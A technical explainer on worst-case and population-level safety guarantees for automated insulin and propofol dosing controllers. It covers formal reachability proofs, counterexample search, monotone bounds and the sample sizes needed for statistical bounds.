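# Worst-case and population-level safety guarantees for controllers that act on variable patients

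## What does it mean to guarantee safety for patients who differ?

Closed-loop drug delivery doses a drug automatically, based on repeated measurements of the patient. A sensor measures an effect of the drug, an algorithm called the controller uses the measurements to calculate the next dose, and a pump delivers it. The patient's response then shows up in the next measurement. Engineers have built such loops for insulin, which people with type 1 diabetes need to keep their blood glucose down, and for propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic that induces and maintains unconsciousness. Too much or too little of either drug is harmful, and the right dose for one person can be dangerous for another. Doctors usually cannot measure beforehand the traits that cause this difference, such as how strongly insulin lowers a person's glucose.

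Designers can use two kinds of mathematical guarantee when patients differ. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the safety limits hold for every patient in a stated set. A population guarantee is a bound on the probability that the limits fail to hold for a patient drawn from a stated distribution. The same choice arises in guaranteed-safe AI, a research programme that seeks proofs about AI systems acting on people and institutions. Researchers understand how people and institutions respond far less well than they understand physiology.

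### Two loops, with harm on both sides

An insulin loop, or artificial pancreas, connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan state in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* that insulin's action peaks two hours after infusion and lasts up to seven hours. A controller that delivers only insulin cannot remove what it has already delivered, so once the sensor shows an overdose, the patient needs sugar. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is hypoglycaemia, which can cause seizures, loss of consciousness, coma and, in extreme cases, death. Glucose above 180 mg/dL is hyperglycaemia. Levels that stay above 300 mg/dL can lead to ketoacidosis, which is dangerous in the short term, and raised levels damage the kidneys, heart and nerves over the long term. Because low glucose can kill within hours while high glucose mostly does its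 damage over years, a cautious designer has reason to err towards too little insulin.

In a propofol loop, electrodes on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity, and software converts it into an index of the depth of hypnosis, on which lower numbers mean deeper unconsciousness. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) gives the recommended range during general anaesthesia as 40 to 60, and most closed-loop systems aim at 50. A patient who stays above 60 has had too little anaesthetic. Too much propofol lowers blood pressure, and low blood pressure is common in the minutes just after the patient loses consciousness.

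Such loops are already in clinical use. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) added automatic fluid infusion to a robotic system in Japan that doses an opioid painkiller, a muscle relaxant and propofol, and tested the combination in low-risk patients. Mean arterial pressure stayed at 65 mmHg or above for 82% of the time on average, compared with 80% when an anaesthetist managed the fluids. In 5 of the 39 patients in the automatic group, five consecutive doses of a pressure-raising drug failed to bring the pressure back up, and the anaesthetist took over.

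Propofol affects both depth of hypnosis and blood pressure, so the limits on the two can conflict. Yousefi and colleagues cite measurements on 12 patients aged 70 to 85 who received propofol without an opioid. The drug reached half its maximal effect on blood pressure at a concentration of about 2 µg/ml, but half its maximal effect on depth of hypnosis only above 7 µg/ml. Anaesthetists normally add an opioid, which greatly lowers the propofol concentration needed for hypnosis. But when Yousefi and colleagues simulated nine at-risk patients who had also received an opioid, a safety system built on an exact model of each patient could not complete induction in every case while keeping the fall in pressure under 40%. It could with a limit of 50%. For some patients, the designer may therefore have to loosen one limit before any guarantee is possible.

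The amount of harm caused by low blood pressure is less certain than the harm caused by low glucose. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (Buré, Joachim and Di Meglio, 2026) cites an association between even short episodes below 55 to 65 mmHg and kidney injury, heart injury and death, but sicker patients may be more prone to both low pressure and these outcomes. *Individualized versus conventional intraoperative blood pressure management among major non-cardiac surgery patients* (Alshammari, Ali and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine randomised trials with 4,017 patients that compared targets tailored to each patient's baseline with conventional targets. Tailoring raised the mean pressure by 5.5 mmHg and reduced delirium, but made no detectable difference to kidney injury (risk ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.15) or deaths (0.96, 0.63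 to 1.46). Commentators on two 2025 trials, quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025), drew the same lesson about using drugs to aim for higher pressures. Conventional care in most of the nine trials already aimed at about 65 mmHg, so the results don't show what happens to patients whose pressure falls well below that. Control theory can prove that a controller keeps the pressure above 65 mmHg, but showing that this protects the kidneys requires medical evidence.

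### Variation between patients and within one patient

Patient parameters are the numbers in a physiological model that differ between people or over time. The differences between people are large. In *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) gave three simulated people the same 5 units of insulin and the same meal with 75 g of carbohydrate, and got three different glucose curves. Among their 100 simulated adults, the daily insulin requirement ranged from 21 to 98 units. Surgical patients also vary. In a cohort that Buré and colleagues analysed, one injection of noradrenaline raised blood pressure by a median of 24%, with the middle half of patients between 15% and 31%.

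The same patient can also respond differently to a drug at different times. *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, by Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, starts from their earlier finding that people with type 1 diabetes were less sensitive to insulin after breakfast than after lunch or dinner, although the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. During an operation, a patient's response to propofol changes whenever the anaesthetist changes the opioid.

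*An Intraoperative Glucose Control Benchmark for Formal Verification* (Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2015) lets 18 parameters range over intervals but holds each one constant throughout the surgery. A proof of that form covers both people who respond weakly to insulin and people who respond strongly, but not a person who responds weakly at eight in the morning and strongly at noon. Holding the parameters constant may be a fair simplification for an operation of a few hours, but it is not one for a device that someone wears for years.

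Probabilities are ambiguous in a related way. Suppose a dosing rule causes hypoglycaemia with probability 5%. If the variation is all between people, one patient in twenty has hypoglycaemia at every dose and the others never do. If it is all within people and independent from dose to dose, every patient has an episode about once in twenty doses, and after ten doses about 40% of patients have had at least one. A controller can learn about differences between people, because a patient who was sensitive yesterday is still sensitive today, but what it learns about a patient becomes outdated when the variation is within that person.

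### The two guarantees in symbols

Let $x(t)$ be the state of patient and controller together at time $t$: glucose in the blood and tissues, insulin still on its way from the skin, the controller's memory. Let $\theta$ be the patient parameters, $x_0$ the starting state and $d$ the disturbances, such as meals and sensor errors. Let $K$ be the set of safe states, for instance all those with glucose between 70 and 300 mg/dL. The physiological equations and the controller together fix the whole course of $x(t)$ once $\theta$, $x_0$ and $d$ have values. The worst-case guarantee is then

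$$\forall \theta \in \Theta,\ \forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall d \in D,\ \forall t \in [0,T]:\quad x(t;\theta,x_0,d) \in K .$$

The guarantee requires the state to stay safe at every moment up to time $T$, for every patient in $\Theta$, every allowed starting state in $X_0$ and every allowed disturbance in $D$. Together, these three sets form the modelled set, which is everything the proof covers. The same controller has to work for the whole modelled set because nobody can tell it which $\theta$ it is treating.

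The set can take different forms. Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues state the full problem using parameter ranges that are deliberately too wide, such as 0 to 300 kg for body weight, but their first proof covers only part of those ranges. Yousefi and colleagues instead use ten models of the blood-pressure response, each fitted to one at-risk patient. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan consider a 12-hour night, fix the physiology at one published set of values, and vary the circumstances: a meal of 50 to 90 g of carbohydrate, a starting glucose of 120 to 160 mg/dL, and any sensor error of up to 10 mg/dL either way. All three are worst-case statements, but the last concerns a single patient under many circumstances. Proofs of such statements typically work by enclosing every state the loop can reach.

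For the population guarantee, a distribution $F$ over patient parameters takes the place of the set:

$$\Pr_{\theta \sim F}\big[\,\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall d \in D,\ \forall t \in [0,T]:\ x(t;\theta,x_0,d) \in K\,\big] \ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

Under a population-level guarantee, a patient drawn at random from the distribution $F$ stays safe throughout with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The failure probability $\varepsilon$ is the share of cases that the designer allows to break the limits. Staying safe here means staying within the limits even with the worst meal and the worst sensor error. If the designer draws meals and sensor errors at random too, $F$ describes whole scenarios and the guarantee is weaker. Researchers usually establish the bound by simulating many patients drawn from $F$.

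The worst-case claim is false if even one patient in $\Theta$ crosses a limit, however rare that patient is. The population claim can still be true, as long as the total probability of a crossing is at most $\varepsilon$. But establishing the population claim requires knowing how common each kind of patient is, which isn't necessary for the worst-case claim.

Some probability bounds that look like population guarantees apply only to an individual patient. Buré and colleagues choose a noradrenaline dose so that the probability of any pressure reading below 65 mmHg stays under a level $\alpha$. The probability accounts for what is still unknown about that one patient after about ten minutes of readings. In a test on 4,096 virtual patients with $\alpha$ at 5%, the method recommended a dose for 74% and left the others to the clinician. Of the patients who got a recommendation, 6.9% had a reading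 below 65 mmHg. If each patient's probability had been right, that share would have been about 5% or less.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Much of the work on insulin controllers takes its equations and patients from the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator, a program built by researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova. It models how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver, how the tissues and kidneys remove it, and how insulin travels from the skin into the blood and takes effect. Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues count 13 states and 32 parameters, but Kovatchev and colleagues give 26 free parameters for the first version, and *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* gives 36. The program comes with 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each defined by a complete set of parameter values. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration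 (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal tests of insulin controllers, and that April it allowed a human trial based on simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues warn that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people.

A population guarantee takes $F$ as given, and the simulator's history illustrates what an $F$ can be based on. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that for the first version they had reliable parameter distributions only for adults without diabetes. They kept the spread of those distributions and the correlations between parameters, shifted the averages to fit type 1 diabetes, and shifted them again for children and adolescents. For the 2013 version they also discarded virtual patients with implausible physiology and those furthest from the average. These choices are reasonable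 for a test bed, but they matter more for a claim that fewer than 5% or 1% of patients come to harm, because that claim depends on the unusual patients, for whom there is the least data.

A worst-case guarantee does not require knowing how common each kind of patient is, but it does require specifying the set of patients it covers. Testing on the 300 virtual patients does not provide such a guarantee for everyone with type 1 diabetes because, as Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nothing formally guarantees that those 300 cover the whole population. They therefore use wide ranges of patient parameters, although these ranges are only as good as the clinical studies behind them.

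Both guarantees assume that the equations are correct, but the simulator's equations have also had to be revised. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In the 2013 revision, Dalla Man and colleagues made insulin act more strongly once glucose falls below its usual level, and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, both versions still produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at any hour of the day. The simulator did not include variation over the day until 2017. A proof about the 2008 equations would still be mathematically correct, but it would describe a body that handles low glucose differently from a real one. Wider parameter ranges would not have fixed this, because no parameter values can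 add a missing hormone to the equations.

### One dose under each guarantee

An invented example small enough for a pocket calculator shows how far apart the two guarantees can lie. A patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, and a controller gives a single dose of $u$ units of insulin, which must not take the glucose below 70. The drop is $S$ times the dose, where $S$, in mg/dL per unit, is the patient's sensitivity:

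$$G = 200 - S\,u \ \ge\ 70 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S\,u \le 130 .$$

Nobody knows $S$ for a particular patient, but doctors use a rough counterpart called the correction factor. The 2013 simulator computes it as 1,700 divided by total daily insulin. For the earlier simulated adults, whose total daily insulin ranged from 21 to 98 units, this gives correction factors between about 17 and 80.

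For the worst-case guarantee, let $S$ lie anywhere between 20 and 200. The dose has to be safe for the most sensitive patient, so $u = 130/200 = 0.65$ units. For the population guarantee, let $S$ have a log-normal distribution with median 50, so that $\ln S$ follows a bell curve centred on $\ln 50$, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With a failure probability of 5%, the dose has to be safe up to the 95th percentile of $S$, which is $50\,e^{1.645 \times 0.4} \approx 96.5$. The dose is then $130/96.5 \approx 1.35$ units, about twice the worst-case dose.

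| Sensitivity $S$ (mg/dL per unit) | Glucose after 0.65 units | Glucose after 1.35 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (lower end of the interval) | 187 | 173 |
| 50 (median patient) | 168 | 133 |
| 96.5 (95th percentile) | 137 | 70 |
| 120 | 122 | 38 |
| 200 (upper end of the interval) | 70 | below zero: the equation fails |

The worst-case dose leaves the median patient near 168 mg/dL, still close to the top of the usual target range of 70 to 180. The dose with a 5% failure probability leaves the same patient near 133 but sends one patient in twenty below 70. If the log-normal distribution is right, only about 0.03% of patients have a sensitivity above 200, so the worst-case dose gives up about 35 mg/dL of improvement in the median patient to protect very rare patients.

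The calculation only counts crossings of the limit, so it treats a patient who ends at 69 the same as the patient with $S = 120$, who ends at 38 and may well lose consciousness. It also ignores high glucose, meals, sensor errors and any later correction by the controller. The impossible value in the last row comes from the straight-line equation, which no real body follows that far.

Each dose depends on a single value of $S$ from the sensitive end of the scale. If the interval for $S$ stopped at 150 instead of 200, the worst-case dose would rise from 0.65 to 0.87 units. If the log standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the dose with a 5% failure probability would fall from 1.35 to 1.14 units, and a controller that still gave 1.35 units would send about 9% of patients below 70.

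## How is a controller proved safe for every patient in a parameter range?

In the example of a single insulin dose, glucose decreased linearly as sensitivity increased, so checking the most sensitive patient was enough. A closed loop is harder to check because it doses repeatedly for hours, and each dose depends on readings that earlier doses have shifted. The range of even one parameter also contains infinitely many patients, so simulation cannot cover them all. The usual method of proof is to calculate with whole sets of patients at once.

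### From an unknown number to an interval

Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues, who set the surgical benchmark, treat each patient parameter as an extra state of the system that never changes. Their equation for $X$, the delayed effect of insulin in the tissues, is

$$\dot X = \frac{P_{2U}}{V_i}\,I_p - P_{2U}\,X - P_{2U}\,I_b ,$$

where $I_p$ is the insulin in the blood, $P_{2U}$ sets how quickly the effect follows it, $V_i$ is the volume the insulin spreads through and $I_b$ is the patient's usual insulin level. To these they add $\dot P_{2U} = 0$, with a starting value anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1 per minute, and do the same for the other parameters. An unknown parameter has now become an unknown starting value, so any method that can handle a range of starting states can also handle a range of patients. Together with the 7 physiological states, the two inputs, the last glucose reading and two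 clocks, the 18 parameters bring the benchmark to 30 variables.

### Enclosing every course at once

The reachable set contains every state that the patient and controller together can reach from the allowed starting points. Software generally cannot compute this set exactly for nonlinear equations like these, so it computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set does not touch the unsafe region, no patient can reach that region. If it does, some patient may reach the unsafe region, or the larger set may just overestimate the reachable set by too much.

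Enclosures easily become loose. In the surgical model, glucose moves from the blood to the tissues at a rate $k_1 G_p$, with $k_1$ between 0.02 and 0.1 per minute. If the blood holds 200 mg of glucose per kg of body weight, between 4 and 20 mg/kg moves to the tissues each minute. Plain interval arithmetic computes the loss from the blood and the gain in the tissues separately, so it allows 4 mg/kg to leave the blood while 20 mg/kg arrives in the tissues. The enclosure then includes states with 16 mg/kg of glucose that came from nowhere, and the next step starts from that enclosure. A related error, the wrapping effect, occurs when the software draws a simple shape such as a box around a tilted or curved set at every step and carries the extra space forward.

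Iraky and Sogokon (2026) explain in *TERA* that Taylor models reduce both errors because they track how each state depends on the others. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time, the starting state and the parameters, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Over one short time step, it describes a tube that contains every possible course. A chain of these tubes is called a flowpipe.

Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. The equation is $\dot x = x^2$, the starting value $z$ lies between 1 and 1.25, and the time step is 1/8. They guess that the solution is

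$$x(t) = z + z^2 t + e(t), \qquad |e(t)| \le \tfrac18 .$$

To check the guess, they take any course inside this tube, put it into the right-hand side of the equation and integrate from $z$. The result differs from $z + z^2t$ by between −3/64 and 21/256 (about −0.05 and 0.08), which is within the permitted ±0.125. The operation therefore turns every course in the tube into one that is also in the tube. The true solution is the one course that the operation leaves unchanged, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it lies in the tube. This check covers every $z$ in the range. A patient parameter would be one more variable in the polynomial.

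These guarantees depend on software that computes the bounds correctly. Qian and Platzer wrote an independent checker in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, and in the process found soundness bugs in two existing implementations. Such a bug can make a program report an enclosure that does not contain every course. Anyone who relies on a flowpipe to show that a dosing device is safe therefore has good reason to check the result separately.

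### A whole night for one patient

Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan used flowpipes to track an insulin control loop through a 12-hour night. Their deliberately simple controller has five preset insulin rates. It moves to a higher rate when the sensor reading rises past 80, 120, 180 or 300 mg/dL, and returns to the lower rate when the reading falls 5 mg/dL below that threshold. It selects a rate every five minutes, or 144 times a night.

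For each five-minute step, the software computes the flowpipe at a constant insulin rate and reads off the range of glucose at the end. It then allows for the sensor error of up to 10 mg/dL and lists every rate the controller might choose next. If true glucose lies between 112 and 125, for example, the reading could be anything from 102 to 135, so the controller might stay at its present rate or move up to the next one. The software splits the set and follows both cases. Two possible choices at each of 144 steps would produce too many sets to follow, so the software merges sets from the same moment into one box that contains them. Merging discards some of the relations that the Taylor models had kept. Each run took about four to five minutes.

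They tried two sets of insulin rates, with these results when sensor error was included:

| Property | Lower rates (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4) | Higher rates (0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never below 70 mg/dL | proved | proved |
| Glucose never above 300 mg/dL | not proved, though simulations showed no violation | proved |
| Glucose between 70 and 180 during the last two hours | not proved | not proved |

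In the middle row, the flowpipe crosses 300 at the lower rates but none of the simulated courses does, so the crossing may be an artifact of a loose enclosure. The paper describes the property in the last row as violated, but a flowpipe that leaves the range does not prove that a patient would.

These proofs cover all the meals, starting values and sensor errors in the modelled set, but only one set of patient parameters. The equation for $X$ that the surgical benchmark writes with letters appears here as

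$$\dot X = -0.0278\,X + 0.0278\,(18.2129\,I_p - 100.25).$$

Here $P_{2U}$ is fixed at 0.0278, and $V_i$ and $I_b$ also have fixed values, so the proof does not cover a person whose tissues respond to insulin twice as strongly, even if that person eats the same meal.

The proof also uses a fitted curve in place of the simulator's equations for digestion. The curve is reported to be within about 0.03 per gram of carbohydrate of the original. Its formula gives a peak of about 0.10 per gram, so an error of that size would be nearly a third of the peak. The flowpipe does not include this error, because the original equations are themselves an approximation to error-prone laboratory measurements. Leaving it out is reasonable for a case study, but it means that the proof applies to the fitted curve and not to the simulator's original equations.

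### Searching for one violation

A different kind of tool searches for a single case of harm instead of enclosing everything that can happen. dReach, which Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) present in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, takes the worst-case guarantee and looks for a counterexample:

$$\exists\, \theta \in \Theta,\ \exists\, x_0 \in X_0,\ \exists\, t \in [0,T]:\quad x(t;\theta,x_0) \in U ,$$

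where $U$ is the unsafe region. If no patient, starting state and moment satisfy the formula, the controller is safe.

No algorithm can settle such questions exactly in general, so Gao and colleagues relax them slightly, replacing each condition of the form $f > 0$ with $f > -\delta$ for a chosen small number $\delta$. (This $\delta$ is a numerical tolerance, unrelated to the confidence of a population guarantee.) The solver returns one of two answers. "Safe" means that the original formula has no solution, and it is exact despite the relaxation. "δ-unsafe" means that the relaxed formula has a solution, which may be a real violation or only a near miss. Gao and colleagues argue that users should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe anyway, because small disturbances are unavoidable in practice. This seems right for drug delivery, where errors in the sensor and the physiology are far larger than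 any sensible $\delta$.

The solver divides the ranges into boxes. It encloses the courses that start from a box and discards the box if none of them can be unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again. Each additional uncertain parameter adds a direction in which it may have to cut, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially. Searching is also not always faster than enclosing. Gao and colleagues give a system of only three equations for which dReach does not finish in reasonable time. Flow*, the flowpipe program that Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan later used, quickly finds a tight enclosure for the same system.

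Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues used dReach for their surgical benchmark. The controller gets a blood glucose reading about every 30 minutes and sets the insulin infusion from the current value and the change since the last one. At 60 mg/dL or below, it stops the insulin and gives glucose intravenously, which a home insulin pump cannot do. Blood glucose was considered safe between 60 and 180 mg/dL. The model includes a monitoring phase before the protocol starts, and patients whose glucose leaves a control range during it (for example, 70 to 130 mg/dL) are not admitted, so the proof doesn't cover them.

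| Starting state | Patient parameters | Longest completed proof | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | Full range | depth 3, up to 1 hour of surgery | 30 hours |
| Full range | One nominal patient | depth 7, up to 3.5 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Small box | Small box around the nominal patient | depth 7, up to 3.5 hours | 8.1 hours |

In all three cases, the computation did not finish at the next depth. At depth 3, letting the parameters vary raised the computing time from 0.1 hours to 30 hours. Depth counts discrete changes in the model, which include both glucose readings and changes in the body, such as the kidneys starting to excrete glucose. The hours in the table are therefore maxima, because a patient whose body goes through such changes reaches the depth limit sooner.

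The paper gives the small box as the nominal values ± 0.5, without units, so its size is unclear. The 0.5 cannot be an absolute amount for every parameter, because some nominal rates are as low as 0.01 per minute and would become negative. The paper suggests dividing the full ranges into small boxes and proving each one separately, given enough computing power. Cutting each of the 18 parameter ranges in half gives $2^{18}$, or 262,144, boxes. Even if each took 8.1 hours, which is optimistic for boxes that large, one machine would need about 240 years. Many machines could share the work, but halving every range again would multiply it by another 262,144.

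It is also puzzling that the full ranges came out as safe, because they include a body weight of 0 kg. The equations divide the insulin dose by body weight, so an ordinary dose produces an enormous concentration in some members of the set. One possible explanation is that Gao and colleagues define the search over a bounded state space. If the benchmark's declared ranges set those bounds, the search would drop any trajectory in which plasma insulin rises above 30 pmol/kg instead of counting it as a violation. A complete proof would then need a separate argument that no patient leaves the declared ranges.

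Newer tools address the computational burden. *Closing the Loop* (2026) keeps linear relations between variables from one time step to the next, which plain interval methods discard, and uses branch-and-bound, which systematically splits a problem into smaller cases. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the output of a neural-network controller and computing a Taylor-model flowpipe while that output stays constant. Both methods apply to neural-network controllers in general and were not developed for patients. They might extend the surgical proof beyond one hour, but showing this would require running them with all 18 parameters uncertain.

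### When the extreme patients are enough

For some equations, a proof over a whole range needs only two simulations. De Pereda, Romero-Vivó and colleagues (2012), in *On the prediction of glucose concentration under intra-patient variability*, worked with the Hovorka model, another widely used description of glucose and insulin. One of its equations for the action of insulin is

$$\dot x_1 = -k_{a1}\,x_1 + k_{b1}\,I .$$

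Raising $k_{b1}$ or the insulin level $I$ can only raise $x_1$, and raising $k_{a1}$ can only lower it. A response that moves in only one direction as a parameter rises is called monotone. A simulation with the highest $k_{b1}$, the highest insulin and the lowest $k_{a1}$ therefore gives a curve that lies above that of every other patient in the range at every moment, and a simulation with the opposite extremes gives a curve that lies below them all. Two simulations are enough however many parameters are uncertain.

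Not every parameter behaves this way. In the Hovorka model, glucose from a meal enters the blood at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{t\,e^{-t/\tau}}{\tau^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which absorption peaks. At any given time $t$ the rate is highest for $\tau = t/2$. Suppose $\tau$ lies between 20 and 50 minutes. One hour after the meal, the patient with $\tau = 30$ absorbs glucose over 20% faster than a patient at either end of the range, so checking only the ends would miss the worst case. De Pereda and colleagues deal with this by also checking $\tau = t/2$ whenever it falls inside the interval.

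The exchange of glucose between blood and tissues needs a different remedy. The same exchange rate appears in two equations, which is why the interval calculation above created glucose from nothing. The method rewrites the model in terms of blood glucose and the total glucose in blood and tissues, so that this rate appears only once. The rewritten equations are still not monotone under all conditions, so the method uses two slightly altered models that are monotone, one always above the original and one always below it.

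The calculation allowed 5% uncertainty in every parameter and starting value, followed an 80 kg patient for five hours after a 60 g meal and 3 units of insulin, and took 0.027 seconds. The glucose band it produced was at most 1.85% larger in area than the region filled by random simulations. Both the band and the simulations ranged from hypoglycaemia to hyperglycaemia, so the spread comes from the model rather than from a loose bound. Five per cent is also small compared with the 30% that *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* uses for variation within a single patient. If a fixed dose can lead to both extremes at 5%, no dose chosen in advance is likely to be safe across realistic ranges, so the controller has to adjust the dose as glucose readings come in.

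That correction removes the monotonicity that made the proof easy. In a closed loop, higher glucose leads to more insulin, which later lowers glucose. By the sign test that de Pereda and colleagues use, a loop with this kind of negative feedback is not monotone. The most sensitive patient may then no longer be the one in most danger, because their glucose falls early and the controller cuts their insulin early. A patient whose insulin acts late could end up with lower glucose. The method can still bound glucose between two readings, while the dose is fixed. De Pereda and colleagues show this with 30-minute predictions that restart every 15 minutes.

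### A proof that looks only at the limits

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, design a controller for which they can prove safety with pen and paper. They use the Bergman minimal model, which has three states:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot G &= -S_G\,G - X\,(G+G_b) + D,\\
\dot X &= -P_2\,X + P_3\,I,\\
\dot I &= -n\,(I+I_b) + u/V .
\end{aligned}$$

$G$ is the patient's glucose level minus its usual level $G_b$. $X$ is the action of insulin, $I$ is plasma insulin relative to its usual level $I_b$, $D$ is glucose arriving from meals, $u$ is the pump rate and $V$ is the volume in which insulin spreads. $S_G$ is the rate at which glucose returns to its usual level without extra insulin. The parameters $S_G$, $P_2$, $P_3$ and $n$ can take any values in stated intervals, and $D$ any value from zero to a maximum $\overline D$.

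The controller works in three stages. It first sets a target for insulin action, $X_{ref}$, which is zero while glucose is in the lower half of the safe range and rises to a maximum $\kappa_1$ at the upper limit. It then sets a target for plasma insulin based on the gap between $X_{ref}$ and the estimated insulin action. Finally, it sets the pump rate based on the gap between the plasma insulin target and estimated plasma insulin. Each gap must stay within a band that narrows over time, from $p_X$ to $q_X$ for insulin action. Only glucose is measurable, so a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden states from noisy readings, estimates the rest. The theorem assumes that the filter's error in insulin action is at most $\Delta_X$.

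Their theorem is that if glucose and both gaps start within their limits and six inequalities hold, glucose stays between the lower limit $\underline G$ and the upper limit $\overline G$ forever, and the pump never has to exceed its maximum rate. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose glucose touches the lower limit for the first time. At that moment it cannot be rising. But the target for insulin action is zero there, so the true insulin action is at most $p_X + \Delta_X$, and a meal can only push glucose up. Write $g = -\underline G$ for how far the lower limit lies below the patient's usual level. The body pulls glucose back up towards that level at a rate of $S_G\,g$, while the remaining insulin action pulls it down at a rate of at most $p_X+\Delta_X$ times the glucose level itself, which is $G_b-g$. Glucose must therefore be rising, which is a contradiction, whenever

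$$\underline S_G\,g \ >\ (G_b-g)\,(p_X+\Delta_X),$$

where $\underline S_G$ is the lowest value of $S_G$ in its interval. Similar arguments cover the upper limit and the two gaps.

This kind of proof has two large advantages over the computed ones. Its guarantee has no time limit, whereas dReach stopped at 3.5 hours even with the parameters fixed. It also covers a patient whose sensitivity drifts during the day but stays within the interval, because the argument uses only the bounds on the parameters at the moment of contact.

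The paper's nominal values show how demanding the inequality is. With $G_b = 80$ mg/dL and a lower limit of 70, $g$ is 10. With $S_G = 0.028$ per minute, the inequality becomes

$$0.28 \ >\ 70\,(p_X+\Delta_X) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_X+\Delta_X < 0.004 \text{ per minute.}$$

This is the margin left for tracking error and estimation error together. If the patient's usual glucose is 72 instead of 80, the margin shrinks to 0.0008. If the usual level is 70 or lower, the inequality cannot hold, because the body no longer pulls glucose up from the limit.

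Singh and colleagues do not give numerical values for the intervals over which their six inequalities hold, for the gains, or for $\overline D$. In 300 simulations on the Bergman model, they varied $S_G$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ by 30% and changed the time and size of meals, and glucose stayed between 70 and 180 in every run. These results are encouraging but do not establish that the inequalities hold for those ranges.

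A rough calculation suggests that the six inequalities may not all hold together. One of them requires insulin action to fade fast enough when the target drops. With $P_2$ at its nominal 0.025 per minute and $q_X$ below 0.004, the target $X_{ref}$ must change by less than 0.0001 per minute each minute. The upper limit requires $\kappa_1$ to be large enough to counter a meal. In the paper's simulation, a 70 g lunch took glucose to 167 mg/dL, which is 87 mg/dL above the usual level. At the peak, glucose inflow equals outflow, so unless insulin action was below its usual level, the meal was supplying at least $0.028 \times 87 \approx 2.4$ mg/dL per minute. That requires $\kappa_1$ to be above $2.4/180 \approx 0.013$. At the permitted speed, $X_{ref}$ would need over two hours to go from zero to $\kappa_1$, so glucose would have to take at least that long to climb from 125 to 180 mg/dL. After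 a large unannounced meal, it could easily climb faster. The conflict isn't certain without the gains and the exact shape of the target function, but it is hard to see how all six inequalities could hold for the simulated meals.

The treatment of measurement error also leaves gaps. The first stage of the controller's design uses the patient's true glucose, and none of the six inequalities includes the error bound for glucose. This matters little at the lower limit, because the target is zero for any reading below 125. Near the upper limit, a reading that is too low would make the controller call for less insulin than the proof assumes. The bounds on the other two errors are three standard deviations, taken from a filter that uses nominal parameters for every patient. Even if the errors were normally distributed and the filter had the right parameters, each error would have about a 0.3% chance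 of exceeding its bound at any given moment, whereas the theorem requires the bounds to hold at every moment for every patient in the range.

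## How is a probability of safety over a patient population established?

Every extra uncertain parameter makes a worst-case proof slower to compute. A population guarantee avoids this slowdown because researchers simulate only a random sample of patients, then use statistics to bound the share of all patients who would come to harm. They need a larger sample to support a smaller failure probability, but not to handle more parameters.

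### From measured patients to a bound

Researchers measure glucose and insulin in a group of real patients. They find the parameter values that best reproduce each person's measurements and fit a distribution $F$ to those values, including the correlations between them. A computer then draws virtual patients from $F$ and simulates each one under the controller. One simulation cannot cover every meal and sensor error, so the computer usually draws those at random too, which gives the weaker form of population guarantee.

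Suppose that $N$ independent runs all stay within the safety limits. If the true failure probability were above $\varepsilon$, each run would have a chance below $1-\varepsilon$ of staying within them, and all $N$ together a chance below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The designer makes that chance no larger than a small number $\delta$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

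After that many clean runs, the designer can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05:

| Runs without a failure | Failure probability they support |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

Showing a failure probability ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. For a failure probability of 1%, going from 95% to 99.999% confidence raises the number of runs from 299 to 1,146.

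The formula does not depend on how many parameters vary. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same advantage for Markov decision processes with random parameters, where a few thousand samples gave good bounds.

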